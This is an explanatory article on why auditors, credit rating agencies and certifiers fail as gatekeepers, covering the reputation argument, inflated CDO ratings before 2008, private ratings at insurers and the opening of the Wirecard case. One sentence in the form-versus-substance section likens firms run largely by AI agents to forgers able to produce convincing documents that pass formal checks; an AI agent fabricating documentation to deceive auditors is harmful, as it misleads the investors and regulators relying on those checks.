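# When auditors, rating agencies and certifiers fail as gatekeepers

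## What auditors, rating agencies and certifiers are trusted to do

In company law and the study of corporate fraud, a gatekeeper is a private third party whose approval a firm needs before others will deal with it. Auditors check a company's accounts, credit rating agencies judge whether a borrower will repay, and certifiers attest that a product, factory or way of working meets a published standard. Lenders, shareholders, customers and regulators act on these assessments, mostly without seeing the evidence behind them. The firm being assessed usually chooses and pays the gatekeeper, an arrangement called client-pays, or issuer-pays for credit ratings. Gatekeepers sometimes give a false pass, which is approval of a firm, product or security that does not meet the standard.

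The legal scholar John Coffee distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "gatekeeper" in *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (2019). In the narrow sense, a gatekeeper is anyone who controls a gate and can refuse passage. In the broad sense, it is a repeat player who vouches to investors for someone else, typically a company with a stronger motive to deceive them than the gatekeeper has. Coffee's examples come from finance, but certifiers also fit the broad sense, although the people relying on them are more often customers than investors.

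### Opinions, ratings and certificates

An auditor is an outside accounting firm that tests a sample of the records behind a company's accounts for the past year, then reports to the shareholders whether those accounts give a true picture under the accounting rules. A report without reservations is called a clean, or unqualified, opinion. The auditor gives "reasonable assurance", meaning high confidence short of certainty, that the accounts contain no errors large enough to sway a reader's decisions. A company that loses money every year on a bad product can still earn a clean opinion if its accounts show the losses.

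A credit rating is an agency's published opinion about how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. The best-known letter scale runs from AAA down to D. Anyone thinking of buying the debt can use the rating. The agency works largely from information that the borrower supplies, which it does not audit. One default cannot prove a rating wrong, because some well-rated borrowers will default even if the agency does its work perfectly. Proving that the agency was too generous requires the record of many borrowers with the same rating, so a false pass is harder to prove against a rating agency than against an auditor.

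A certifier states that a product, site or management system conformed to a written standard at the time of inspection. The certificate names the standard, the scope (often a single plant or product line) and usually an expiry date, and the certified firm shows it to customers. It is evidence only of what the standard requires. If the standard requires a documented procedure for handling defects, the certificate is evidence that the firm has a procedure, not that its products have few defects. Certifiers commonly need their own approval, called accreditation, from a higher body.

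### Why outsiders rely on them

A small shareholder cannot walk into a company's warehouse and count the inventory, and it would be wasteful for thousands of shareholders each to do so. Investors rely instead on gatekeepers, whom Coffee describes in *Understanding Enron*, his essay on the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as professionals who vouch for information that investors cannot easily verify. A wrong verdict harms more than the people who bought the shares. Fox (2008), in *Gatekeeper Failures*, a review of Coffee's 2006 book on the subject, points out that shareholder votes, takeover bids and pay tied to the share price all discipline managers, and that all work less well when outsiders have poor information.

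Companies and workers also use gatekeepers because the law requires it. Every American company with publicly traded securities needs audited accounts, whether or not its investors would have paid for them, and governments require licences and credentials for entry to many trades.

Sociologists add a motive that has little to do with information. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt the offices, procedures and credentials that their society regards as proper, and that these bring support, money and better odds of survival whether or not they improve the work. The organisation gains legitimacy, the general belief that it is proper and that others can deal with it. For example, a firm may commission econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes, but they reassure investors, and managers can cite them after a failure as proof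 of prudence. The paper offers a theory with illustrations, many from schools and hospitals, but no measurements. Meyer and Rowan proposed tests for others to run, including whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections.

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 paper) names three pressures that make organisations alike: coercive, mimetic and normative. These pressures also help explain why such credentials spread. A large customer may refuse to buy from uncertified suppliers (coercive), a firm unsure what good practice looks like may copy a certified rival (mimetic), and professional managers may bring the same standards with them from job to job (normative). A firm can face all three pressures without anyone asking whether its product has improved.

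### The reputation argument

The law is part of the reason a gatekeeper might refuse a paying client. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when courts should hold people liable who are not the main wrongdoers but could disrupt the wrong by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant does by declining to sign.

The other part is reputation, which Coffee's *Gatekeepers* (2006) includes in its definition of a gatekeeper. By serving many clients over many years and approving only statements it reasonably believes, a gatekeeper builds up what Coffee calls reputational capital, which it puts at risk each time it signs. Outsiders then believe the client because the gatekeeper has more to lose from a falsehood than the client, and less to gain. Judges have accepted this reasoning. In a 1990 suit against the accounting firm Ernst & Young, the American appeals judge Frank Easterbrook wrote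 that "an accountant's greatest asset is his reputation for honesty" and that joining a client's fraud would be irrational.

Fox restates the argument as a comparison of costs. F is the extra income from approving a doubtful statement, L is the income the gatekeeper would lose if the truth came out, and p is the probability that it does. A gatekeeper that maximises its long-run value refuses to approve the statement whenever p × L is greater than F.

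An auditor with more clients has more to lose by signing bad accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that each client brings in $1 million of profit a year and that exposure would drive away a tenth of them. An auditor with 1,000 clients would lose $100 million a year, so signing bad accounts to keep one client pays only if the chance of exposure is below 1%. An auditor with 20 clients would lose $2 million a year, so signing pays if the chance is below 50%. If the large auditor also earns $9 million a year in profit from consulting for the client with bad accounts, its threshold rises from 1% to 10%.

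The argument holds only if outsiders learn of false passes and can tell a careless gatekeeper from an unlucky one. Often they never learn of them, because a company that overstated its profits may recover and grow into them, and an unsafe factory may go for years without a fire. Coffee thinks outsiders can't identify the careless firms in a market of a few giant accounting firms, since every firm has had scandals and none looks worse than the rest. Fox is unconvinced. Fewer, larger firms each do more audits, which gives outsiders a bigger sample for separating low standards from bad luck, and Arthur Andersen, which audited both Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, did eventually stand out. Fox's statistical argument is stronger, but identifying the worst firm is of limited use if the others are only slightly better.

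The loss of reputation also has to fall on the person who signs, and mostly it does not. A partner who keeps a large client happy collects the reward, while the whole firm shares the damage to its reputation, so the partner's share is smaller in a larger firm. Andersen's audit of WorldCom is an example. According to Fox, who draws on Coffee's book, the audit team concluded in a brainstorming session that managers who wanted to exaggerate income would most likely record running costs as investments. WorldCom's managers were doing this, but the team, which wanted more consulting work from them, did not test for it.

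Client-pays weakens the argument that reputation keeps gatekeepers honest, because a good name brings in business only through the managers who do the hiring. Some managers do want a strict auditor, since hiring one signals that they have nothing to hide. But managers whose pay depends on the share price gain from flattering accounts, and Fox summarizes Coffee's view as "the watchdogs have become the pets of those who feed them". In his 2019 paper, Coffee describes another consequence, which can occur without corruption. If managers would rather have a perfunctory audit, auditors cannot compete on quality, so they compete on price and cut costs by spending less on technology and experienced staff.

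When clients pay, they can also shop around, approaching several gatekeepers and using the one that gives the best verdict. Fox notes that this is harder with audits, because a new auditor takes time and money to learn the business, and investors wonder why the old one left. Shopping around is easier for a firm seeking its first certificate, since its customers never hear about the certifiers it turned down.

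A legal requirement to use a gatekeeper stops firms with something to hide from skipping the check, and it lets the gatekeeper block them by refusing to sign. But it also guarantees demand. A gatekeeper whose name no longer means much to investors can still sell the required signature, so the loss L in the comparison above is smaller. When Fox wrote, two agencies dominated credit rating, and most bond issuers felt they needed a rating from each, so neither agency had much to fear from the other.

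Liability can partly offset a gatekeeper's incentive to please its client, because a gatekeeper that expects to pay damages has a reason to look hard. Coffee argues that this protection weakened in the United States during the 1990s, as gatekeepers came to expect smaller losses and larger gains from going along with managers, and that companies had to correct their published earnings more often. Fox thinks the timing probably explains a good deal of the scandals that followed. The episode supports the general account of incentives, but it covers only one country and one decade, and consulting income and share-based pay were growing at the same time, so it doesn't show which incentive did the most harm.

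### Form and substance

Suppose a company reports $50 million in a bank account and gives its auditor a signed and stamped letter on the bank's paper confirming the balance. The letter is form, meaning the documents and procedures a firm can show, and the money is substance, meaning the fact the letter should prove. An auditor who just files the letter has checked only that the letter exists. An auditor who finds the bank's phone number independently and calls to ask for the balance is checking with a source the company does not control. Calling the number printed on the letter would not be enough, because someone who forged the letter could also answer the phone.

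Checking substance costs more than checking form because it takes longer. It also annoys the client and sometimes turns up an awkward answer. A file of documents is cheap to assemble and looks like diligence if anyone asks later. Anyone who can produce convincing documents cheaply, such as a forger or a firm run largely by AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps), is more likely to pass a check of form than a check of substance.

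A firm's practice can differ from what its certificate implies without any forgery. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations which depend on looking proper let their formal structure and daily work drift apart, because close inspection would only put the inconsistencies on record. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies, they wrote, accept credentials at face value because doing so is more stable than inspecting. Certification is symbolic when a firm holds a certificate but its daily practice stays largely as it was. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this drift as fraud, and they took no position on whether it does harm overall, since people who trust one another's good faith may work better for it. Their argument applies most strongly where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. The worth of a school diploma, or a firm's claim to keep data secure, is much harder to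 test than a car.

### The arithmetic of a seal

An approval should change an outsider's mind more when the check catches more of the bad firms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms are bad, and a check catches 30 of them and passes every sound firm. It approves 970 firms, of which 70, or 7.2%, are bad, compared with 10% before the check. If the check catches 90, it approves 910 firms, of which 10, or 1.1%, are bad. In general, if a share b of firms is bad and the check catches a share c of those, the bad share among approved firms is b(1 − c) / (1 − bc).

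Firms can undo much of this by shopping around. If each gatekeeper catches 30% of bad firms, 30 out of every 100 are rejected at first. But if those 30 all try a second gatekeeper, equally strict and independent of the first, 21 of them are approved, and the approved group is nearly as bad as it would be with no check.

| Check | Bad firms approved | All firms approved | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
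| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Catches 30% of bad firms | 70 | 970 | 7.2% |
| Catches 30%, with a second try | 91 | 991 | 9.2% |
| Catches 90% of bad firms | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| Catches 90%, with a second try | 19 | 919 | 2.1% |
| Rejects 30% of all firms, good or bad | 70 | 700 | 10% |

As the last row shows, a certifier that rejects three in ten applicants looks strict, but its seal carries no information if it cannot tell sound firms from bad ones. Even the weak check in the second row can do harm if buyers treat the seal as proof and drop checks of their own that would have caught more than 30% of the bad firms.

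Famous failures are not enough to tell which row of the table describes the real world. Ten notorious frauds among approved companies could come from a market with 10 bad firms in 910, all now exposed, or from one with 70 in 970, where 60 remain hidden. Coffee, who made Enron the model case of gatekeeper failure, also called it "maddeningly idiosyncratic" and held that it could not by itself be evidence of systematic failure. Estimating how often gatekeepers fail requires a sample chosen without regard to outcomes, such as repeat inspections of randomly picked audits. However, the court files and inquiries from a notorious case can establish whether the gatekeeper never looked at the facts behind the documents, or looked and signed anyway.

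## Credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the three largest credit rating agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, gave their top grade to trillions of dollars of debt backed by riskier loans. They later downgraded much of it. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted more than 11,000 downgrades of securities once rated AAA. Downgrades alone don't show that an agency judged badly, but researchers can say more about this case than about most gatekeeper failures because they obtained records of both the rating one agency's model supported and the rating the agency gave.

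### Making safe debt out of risky loans

A bank can pool two $1 loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and sell two claims on whatever the pool collects. The senior claim gets the first dollar and the junior claim gets the second. This is called tranching, and each claim is a tranche. If one loan defaults, the junior investor loses everything, but the senior investor loses money only if both default.

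If two loans each have a 10% chance of default, a senior claim that loses money only when both default is safer than either loan, but how much safer depends on the correlation between the defaults. If the loans default independently, the chance of a loss on the senior claim is 10% × 10%, or 1%, a tenth of the chance for either loan. If they always default together, for example because both borrowers work at the same factory, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single loan. For a correlation ρ between the two defaults, the chance is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

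| Correlation between defaults | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The pool loses 20 cents on average in every row, and correlation determines only which investor bears the loss. A rating on the senior claim is therefore as much a judgement about correlation as about the borrowers. Analysts have to estimate correlation from past defaults because inspecting the loans one at a time doesn't reveal it, and data from a calm period will make it look low.

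A mortgage-backed security pools thousands of home loans and is sold in tranches. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, does the same with company loans, bonds or tranches of other securities, often mortgage securities. According to *Lemons and CDOs* (2012), CDOs played a key role in the growth of asset-backed securities between 2004 and 2007 because they provided a use for the lower-rated tranches.

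Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) can turn weak collateral into large amounts of top-rated debt. In a draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) studied 916 CDOs whose assets had an average rating of BB+, one step below investment grade (BBB− or better). By value, 84.1% of the rated debt these CDOs issued was AAA, compared with 11.6% for corporate bonds over the same years.

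### How a deal got its rating

The rating agencies gave underwriters, the banks that arranged CDOs, free access to their rating software, so an underwriter usually knew the likely rating before asking for one. It could change the assets or the size of the tranches and run the model again.

The sale of a CDO usually depended on its ratings, and the prospectus typically named the agencies and the minimum ratings required. One CDO, Independence III, could issue its senior notes only if S&P rated them AAA and Moody's rated them Aaa, the equivalent grade.

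Once the underwriter had a target, it sent a summary of the terms to an agency's business manager, who passed it to an analytical manager. The business and analytical sides of the agency then decided whether to take the deal. Often the collateralized debt obligation (CDO) had not yet bought all its assets, so the analyst worked from a description of what it planned to buy. The analyst and the underwriter then went back and forth over the assumptions.

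An underwriter who disliked an agency's rating could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. Until Congress changed the rules in 2010, nobody had to tell investors about the abandoned rating. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, quote two former Moody's managers on how this affected negotiations. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the team that rated CDOs of asset-backed securities, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal, and that the banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt said that underwriters were more than willing to threaten to drop an agency to win a point.

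The formal test for a AAA rating compared two default rates. The agency's credit model estimated the scenario default rate, the share of the pool that would default in a scenario about as rare as the default of a AAA corporate bond. Fitch, for example, set that probability at 0.08% over seven years. The underwriter ran a separate cash-flow analysis to find the break-even default rate, the largest share of the pool that could default while the tranche still received every payment. A tranche qualified if its break-even rate was higher than its scenario rate. In an example from Griffin and Tang, a tranche qualifies because it can withstand defaults of 30.72% and the AAA scenario rate is 30%. The credit model in that example supports a AAA tranche of at most 70% of the pool.

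### What the model allowed and what the agency granted

Griffin and Tang used data from S&P on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). On average, S&P's model supported an AAA rating for 63.4% of a CDO, but 75.5% actually carried that rating. They call the difference between the two shares an adjustment. The average adjustment was 12.1 percentage points, and 84% of adjustments were upward.

An agency can have good reasons to depart from a model, and Moody's, S&P and Fitch all told investors that their committees also considered the manager's experience, insurance and reserve lines of credit. But these features explained almost none of the variation in the adjustments to the AAA share. The best predictor was the model's own result, since the agency added most where the model's AAA share was lowest. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model shares, the agency added 26.8 percentage points to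 a model share of 42.6%. In the highest fifth, it added practically nothing to a share of 85.3%. AAA tranches therefore ended up similar in size even when the pools behind them were very different.

That pattern is suspicious but not conclusive, because if the model's output was noisy, a committee correcting for the noise would pull extreme results towards the average and give low outputs the largest increases without any favouritism. Later performance is a better test. If the adjustments were sound corrections, heavily adjusted CDOs should have done no worse than the others, but they had more downgrades, even after Griffin and Tang controlled for the type of CDO and the year of issue. By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings were still in place.

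The agency also departed from its own published standard for how much default risk a AAA tranche could carry. In the 2012 published version of their paper, Griffin and Tang report that 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the agency's AA standard. From about 1 April 2007, most new deals met the AAA standard exactly, but the agency kept monitoring older deals by the looser one. The researchers searched for an announcement of the change and found none. According to their draft, the looser standard added about 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share, much less than the adjustments did.

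The published paper estimates that AAA tranches had, on average, the cushion against losses of a BBB tranche, which is eight steps lower. According to S&P figures cited in the US Senate's report on the crisis, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, 0.04% of mortgage securities first rated AAA had defaulted by September 2007, against 1.09% of those first rated BBB. The paper's estimate is based on the agency's own model and standards, so it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the fall in house prices. For the same reason, it doesn't establish that the model was right, or that a tranche cut to the model's size would have survived.

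S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had examined over two million emails and found a handful of embarrassing ones, including an analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The 916 CDOs are much stronger evidence than such anecdotes, because they show a systematic gap between the formal method and the ratings given.

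Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that two departments of one agency made different assumptions about the same CDOs. The ratings department dealt with the banks and helped bring in business. The surveillance department monitored each CDO after issue, using the same model but with less client contact. For 355 CDOs, Griffin and Tang compared the assumptions behind the original rating with those in the first surveillance report, no more than 180 days later. The surveillance department's measure of correlation was 14.9% higher on average. The department judged the pool at least one step worse for 36.8% of the CDOs and at least one step better for only 9.9%.

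Based on the surveillance figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test. The agency appears to have ignored these signals, and the CDOs whose correlation estimates had risen most later had more downgrades. Changes in the pools between the two reports do not seem to explain the difference, because it persisted among CDOs that had already bought nearly all their assets. The difference was also large before the market collapsed in 2007.

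### Shopping and catering

There are two accounts of how competition for clients could produce ratings like these. The first is rating shopping, which Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. In their model, each agency reports its true estimate, but estimates differ by chance and issuers publish the most favourable one. Issuers gain little from shopping when assets are simple, because the agencies mostly agree, but complex assets produce more disagreement and therefore more inflated ratings.

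Suppose each agency's estimate of the right AAA share is correct on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the issuer uses the highest of two independent estimates, the AAA share will be about 2.8 points too high on average. With three estimates it will be about 4.2 points too high, so adding a third honest agency makes the published ratings more inflated.

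In rating catering, the agency itself loosens its standards to suit the issuer. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models an agency that weighs the fee for a generous rating against the damage to its reputation if the security fails. In a boom, few securities fail and more investors take ratings on trust, so the expected damage shrinks and the agency knowingly inflates its ratings. Competition makes inflation worse because an issuer refused a generous rating can go to another agency. The model is a version of the general reputation argument in which the probability of exposure falls in good times.

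Shopping and catering call for different remedies. If shopping is the only problem, issuers could be required to disclose every rating they sought, and investors could correct for the missing ones. Disclosure does much less against catering, where the published ratings agree because the agencies have adjusted their ratings towards one another's.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found suggestive evidence of ratings shopping. By January 2008, tranches rated by only one agency, S&P in particular, were more likely to have been downgraded. A single rating may mean that the other agencies would have given lower ones.

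Griffin and colleagues reached a different conclusion using a larger set of 2,790 CDOs and a longer record of downgrades. They found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P did worse than tranches with only one AAA rating. They should have done better if the agencies were rating deals honestly and issuers were shopping among them. Investors had accepted lower yields on the tranches with two AAA ratings, apparently because they believed two opinions were safer than one.

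The same researchers compared the two agencies' inputs for 716 CDOs that both had rated. For the same deal, the agencies' default probabilities differed by 30.3% on average and their default correlations by 57.2%. Put through a common model, the two sets of inputs produced AAA tranches that differed in size by 10.5%. Yet of the dual-rated capital that at least one agency rated AAA, 96.3% was rated AAA by both.

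The adjustments account for much of this agreement. When Moody's model produced 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its result upwards by 7%. In the reverse case, Moody's adjusted upwards by 3.5%. The agencies did not discuss their ratings with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other was thinking. S&P might have been responding to real information that its model left out, and the researchers accept that their regressions only approximate how the agencies interacted. However, both agencies' adjustments predicted later downgrades. When S&P had initially judged a pool riskier than Moody's had, it later downgraded the CDO further than Moody's did, and vice versa. This evidence favours catering as the explanation, though agencies would have no reason to cater if issuers could not shop for ratings.

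Ordinary corporate bonds are easier to judge than CDOs, but competition seems to have hurt their ratings too. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P became more generous and the quality of their ratings fell. They found no evidence of ratings shopping, whereas Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012) found some for bonds near the investment-grade boundary.

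Competition between rating agencies doesn't always lower standards. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (2012) that a new agency's entry into the rating of insurance companies improved the quality of the ratings. An entrant can attract the better firms within each of the incumbent's grades by offering a stricter rating that sets them apart. This strategy requires customers who want to stand out, whereas a CDO underwriter with a fixed AAA target wanted the largest AAA tranche it could get.

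### Whether it matters who pays

Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. The Senate report dates the switch to charging issuers to 1970, although S&P continued to charge investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this delay as a natural experiment, comparing bonds that both Moody's and S&P rated. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit quality, where an agency would have most to gain from a generous rating.

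Both agencies rated the same bonds in the same years, so a change in the economy can't easily explain the result. The study does not show which level of ratings was more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before. It is also limited to corporate bonds in the 1970s, when an agency earned far less from a single issuer than it did thirty years later from an investment bank with a stream of CDOs to rate.

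### The case for honest error

The main rival explanation is that the agencies made mistakes almost anyone using their methods would have made. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) showed in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that valuing CDOs required a high degree of confidence in the inputs. Small errors in these inputs grow with each round of pooling.

Suppose a bank makes two senior claims like the one above, each from a separate pair of independent loans, and pools them. A new senior claim on this pool fails only if all four loans default. The chance of that is 1 in 10,000 if each loan has a 10% chance of default, but 16 in 10,000 if the true rate is 20%. An analyst who underestimates the loans' default rate by a factor of two therefore underestimates the security's by a factor of sixteen, even before any error about correlation.

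The agencies admitted that their correlation assumptions had been too low, but said in their defence that they had drawn them from historical data. Luo and Tang's results partly support this. Their model, which allows for a hidden common factor driving defaults together, would have reduced the amount of AAA CDO debt by 12% on average, given adequate historical data. Removing all the upward and downward adjustments would have reduced it by about 16% (12.1 of 75.5 points). Honest error in the model could therefore have done damage of the same order as generous adjustments made outside it.

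Some of the harm came from how investors used ratings. A rating does not show whether a default would come in an ordinary year or in a general collapse, when investors can least afford the loss. Senior CDO tranches default mainly in a collapse. *CDOs and the Financial Crisis* (2012) calculates that fair yields on CDO tranches were much higher than on corporate bonds with the same rating. An investor who treated all AAA debt alike would have been underpaid for the risk even if every rating had been accurate.

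Honest error does not explain the rest of the evidence. S&P's ratings were most generous relative to its model on the deals that the model scored lowest, whereas an agency that merely believed a mistaken model would have followed it. A mistake about correlation shared across the agency would have appeared in both departments' figures, and it would not have led one agency to move towards its competitor's result. Some of the error may not have been innocent. Frank Raiter, a former S&P manager, told the Senate investigation that the agency would not pay to update its mortgage model with better loan data, because it already dominated the market and a better model would have added nothing to revenue.

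Sharma's claim that virtually no one had anticipated the collapse is also hard to reconcile with the agencies' own publications. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's and S&P began to warn publicly about the mortgage market as early as 2003, but continued to issue inflated ratings until July 2007. The warnings show that the analysts had reason to doubt data from calmer years, though a general warning does not forecast how large the losses will be.

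Some ratings were too high because the model was poor, and others because the agencies overrode it. The studies don't show how many fall into each group, but they provide good evidence that the overriding was systematic and commercially motivated. Investors at the time had little chance of noticing it, because the securities' yields at issuance did not reflect the adjustments or the disagreements between the agencies.

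### Settlements and reforms

S&P settled with the US Justice Department and a group of states in 2015 for about $1.4 billion, and Moody's did the same in 2017 for about $864 million. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. They found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade a firm when doing so would raise its borrowing costs, and that the settlements did not change this. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients, which suggests that fees played a part, although agencies may also hesitate because a higher interest rate can itself push a weak firm towards default.

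The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, called for issuers to disclose the ratings they solicit and directed federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. Disclosure addresses ratings shopping more directly than ratings catering. The European Union encouraged competition between agencies, which Griffin and colleagues warned could lower the quality of ratings without safeguards. Issuers continued to pay for ratings in both places. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) argued that serious problems remained after the American reforms.

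### Private ratings in insurers' portfolios

American states, not the federal government, regulate insurance companies, and state regulators kept using ratings. The amount of capital an insurer must hold against possible losses on its bonds depends on each bond's rating. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate their rules, converts agency ratings into its own risk grades. It graded more than 152,000 securities this way in 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026).

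Many of the newer ratings are private letter ratings, which the agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors. Regulators treat them the same as public ratings when setting an insurer's capital requirement. An investor who pays for a rating may still want it to be high, because a higher rating lowers the investor's capital requirement. Having investors pay instead of issuers would therefore not remove the conflict of interest in this market.

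Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, studied what happened after the NAIC proposed finer grades for setting insurers' capital requirements in 2017. The old rules had six categories and required no more capital for a bond rated A− than for one rated AAA. The new rules, in force since the end of 2021, have twenty categories. Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025, and the insurers facing the largest increases in required capital used private ratings most. If secrecy had been the only attraction, as users of these ratings claim, insurers barely affected by the new rules should have bought just as many privately rated bonds.

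Privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than public ones with the same rating and similar terms, a difference of about three steps on the rating scale. Drexler and Polacek attribute a substantial part of it to the difficulty of selling privately rated bonds. That part is not the agency's error, because ratings measure only default risk. The rest reflects worse credit. Among investment-grade bonds, 0.43% of the privately rated ones defaulted each year, against 0.09% of the publicly rated ones. This comparison rests on few cases, since only 64 privately rated bonds of any grade defaulted, and it counts bonds close to default as defaults.

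In the study, a private rating no longer predicted default once the yield at purchase was taken into account. Buyers had evidently recognised the extra risk and demanded a higher yield for it, which CDO investors had failed to do. The misstated risk mainly affected the regulator, which used the rating to set insurers' capital requirements, and therefore the policyholders whom that capital protects.

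*Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, examined the bonds that 650 life insurers had to write down because of lasting credit losses between 2018 and 2025. According to Swedroe's summary in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*, privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer such a loss within a year as publicly rated bonds of the same grade. The paper estimates that private ratings understate risk by 2.5 to 3.3 rating steps. Even a two-step correction would have required insurers to hold an average of $4.5 billion more capital a year between 2021 and 2025.

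Three smaller agencies, KBRA, DBRS Morningstar and Egan-Jones, supply about 86% of life insurers' private ratings. Few outsiders can see these ratings, so a bad one does less damage to the agency's reputation. KBRA, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, replied to the Columbia study in *Private Credit* (2026), subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing". There are also independent reasons to treat the study with caution. The Royal Gazette reported that it had not yet been peer reviewed and that loss rates, although unexpectedly high, were still below 1%. Those losses came in fairly benign years, however, and a recession would be a harder test of the ratings.

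The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in October 2025 that agencies may have systematically inflated the ratings of private loans held by American insurers. Harris and Healy (2025), in *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*, linked the concern to the collapse of two borrowers, the car-parts maker First Brands and the car lender Tricolor. Privately rated assets make up 12% of American life insurers' portfolios but 36% at Everlake, which the investment firm Blackstone owns, according to the Financial Times column *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* S&P does not automatically accept other agencies' ratings when it assesses an insurer. One of its analysts told Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) that it does its own analysis of the bonds where it is not comfortable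 with them.

State regulators have been slower to check ratings themselves. The NAIC withdrew a report that had found widespread inflation in private ratings, according to CeFPro's *Private credit risks spark clash between regulators and insurers* (2026). It began requiring insurers to file the agency's written reasoning for each private rating, and since 2024 a bond without that document has received a grade equivalent to CCC. The filing is still a formality, however, unless someone at the NAIC checks the reasoning against the borrower's condition.

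The NAIC also voted in 2024 to let its staff challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. Insurance Business' *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* says this power took effect in January 2026 and applies when an agency's rating is more than three steps from the staff's own analysis. However, KBRA says in a separate June 2026 paper that the NAIC has delayed it. An NAIC working group is also drafting a procedure for assessing the agencies themselves. InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* reports opposition from insurers and rating agencies, although the group's chairman promised not to dictate the agencies' methods. As of early November 2026, the group hoped to finish by the end of the year.

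The NAIC has adopted new capital charges for CDOs and similar securities that apply from the end of 2026. For some low-rated tranches, the charge depends on how thin the tranche is as well as on its rating. The NAIC is still testing its assumptions about correlation, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026).

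## Wirecard and its auditor

Wirecard, a payments company on the outskirts of Munich, collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), one of the world's four largest accounting firms, had given it clean opinions for almost a decade. Rating agencies make forecasts, so even careful ones will sometimes be wrong, but EY had the simpler task of checking whether the reported cash was in the bank.

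Outsiders rarely see an auditor's working papers, but a German parliamentary committee of inquiry obtained EY's and appointed four auditors from another firm, led by Martin Wambach, to read them. Their report, Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), describes in detail what EY knew and when. The four had one month and worked on EY's laptops. They treated any step that EY had not documented as not done, so they may have missed checks that EY made but did not record. They gave no verdict on any audit as a whole.

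### The partner business

When someone pays a merchant online by card, a payment service provider passes on the payment data. An acquirer, usually a bank, collects the money from the card company, deducts a fee and pays the merchant. If the merchant never delivers and cannot refund the customer, the acquirer must pay the refund, so it holds back part of the merchant's money as security.

Wirecard did all this itself for some merchants, through its own bank. It said that it referred others to outside companies for a commission, a business it called third-party acquiring. According to dpa-AFX's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026), the three main partners were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines. EY's notes give two reasons for using partners. Wirecard risked its Visa licence if it processed payments for too many merchants selling pornography or gambling,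 and its bank had no licence for some merchants' countries.

On paper, this business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*. The contracts could explain why almost no cash came back to Wirecard. The partners owed Wirecard its commission after six to nine months, but Wirecard had promised to cover their losses and had to provide collateral equal to 33% of the advance payments, such as subscriptions, that customers had made over the previous twelve months. When a commission fell due, the partner relabelled it as collateral instead of paying it.

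Suppose merchants take €300 million a year in subscriptions through one partner. Wirecard owes about €100 million of collateral. If subscriptions rise to €450 million, it owes about €50 million more. If its commissions that year are €40 million, the partner keeps all of them as collateral. A business that grew fast enough could report profits for years without paying out any cash.

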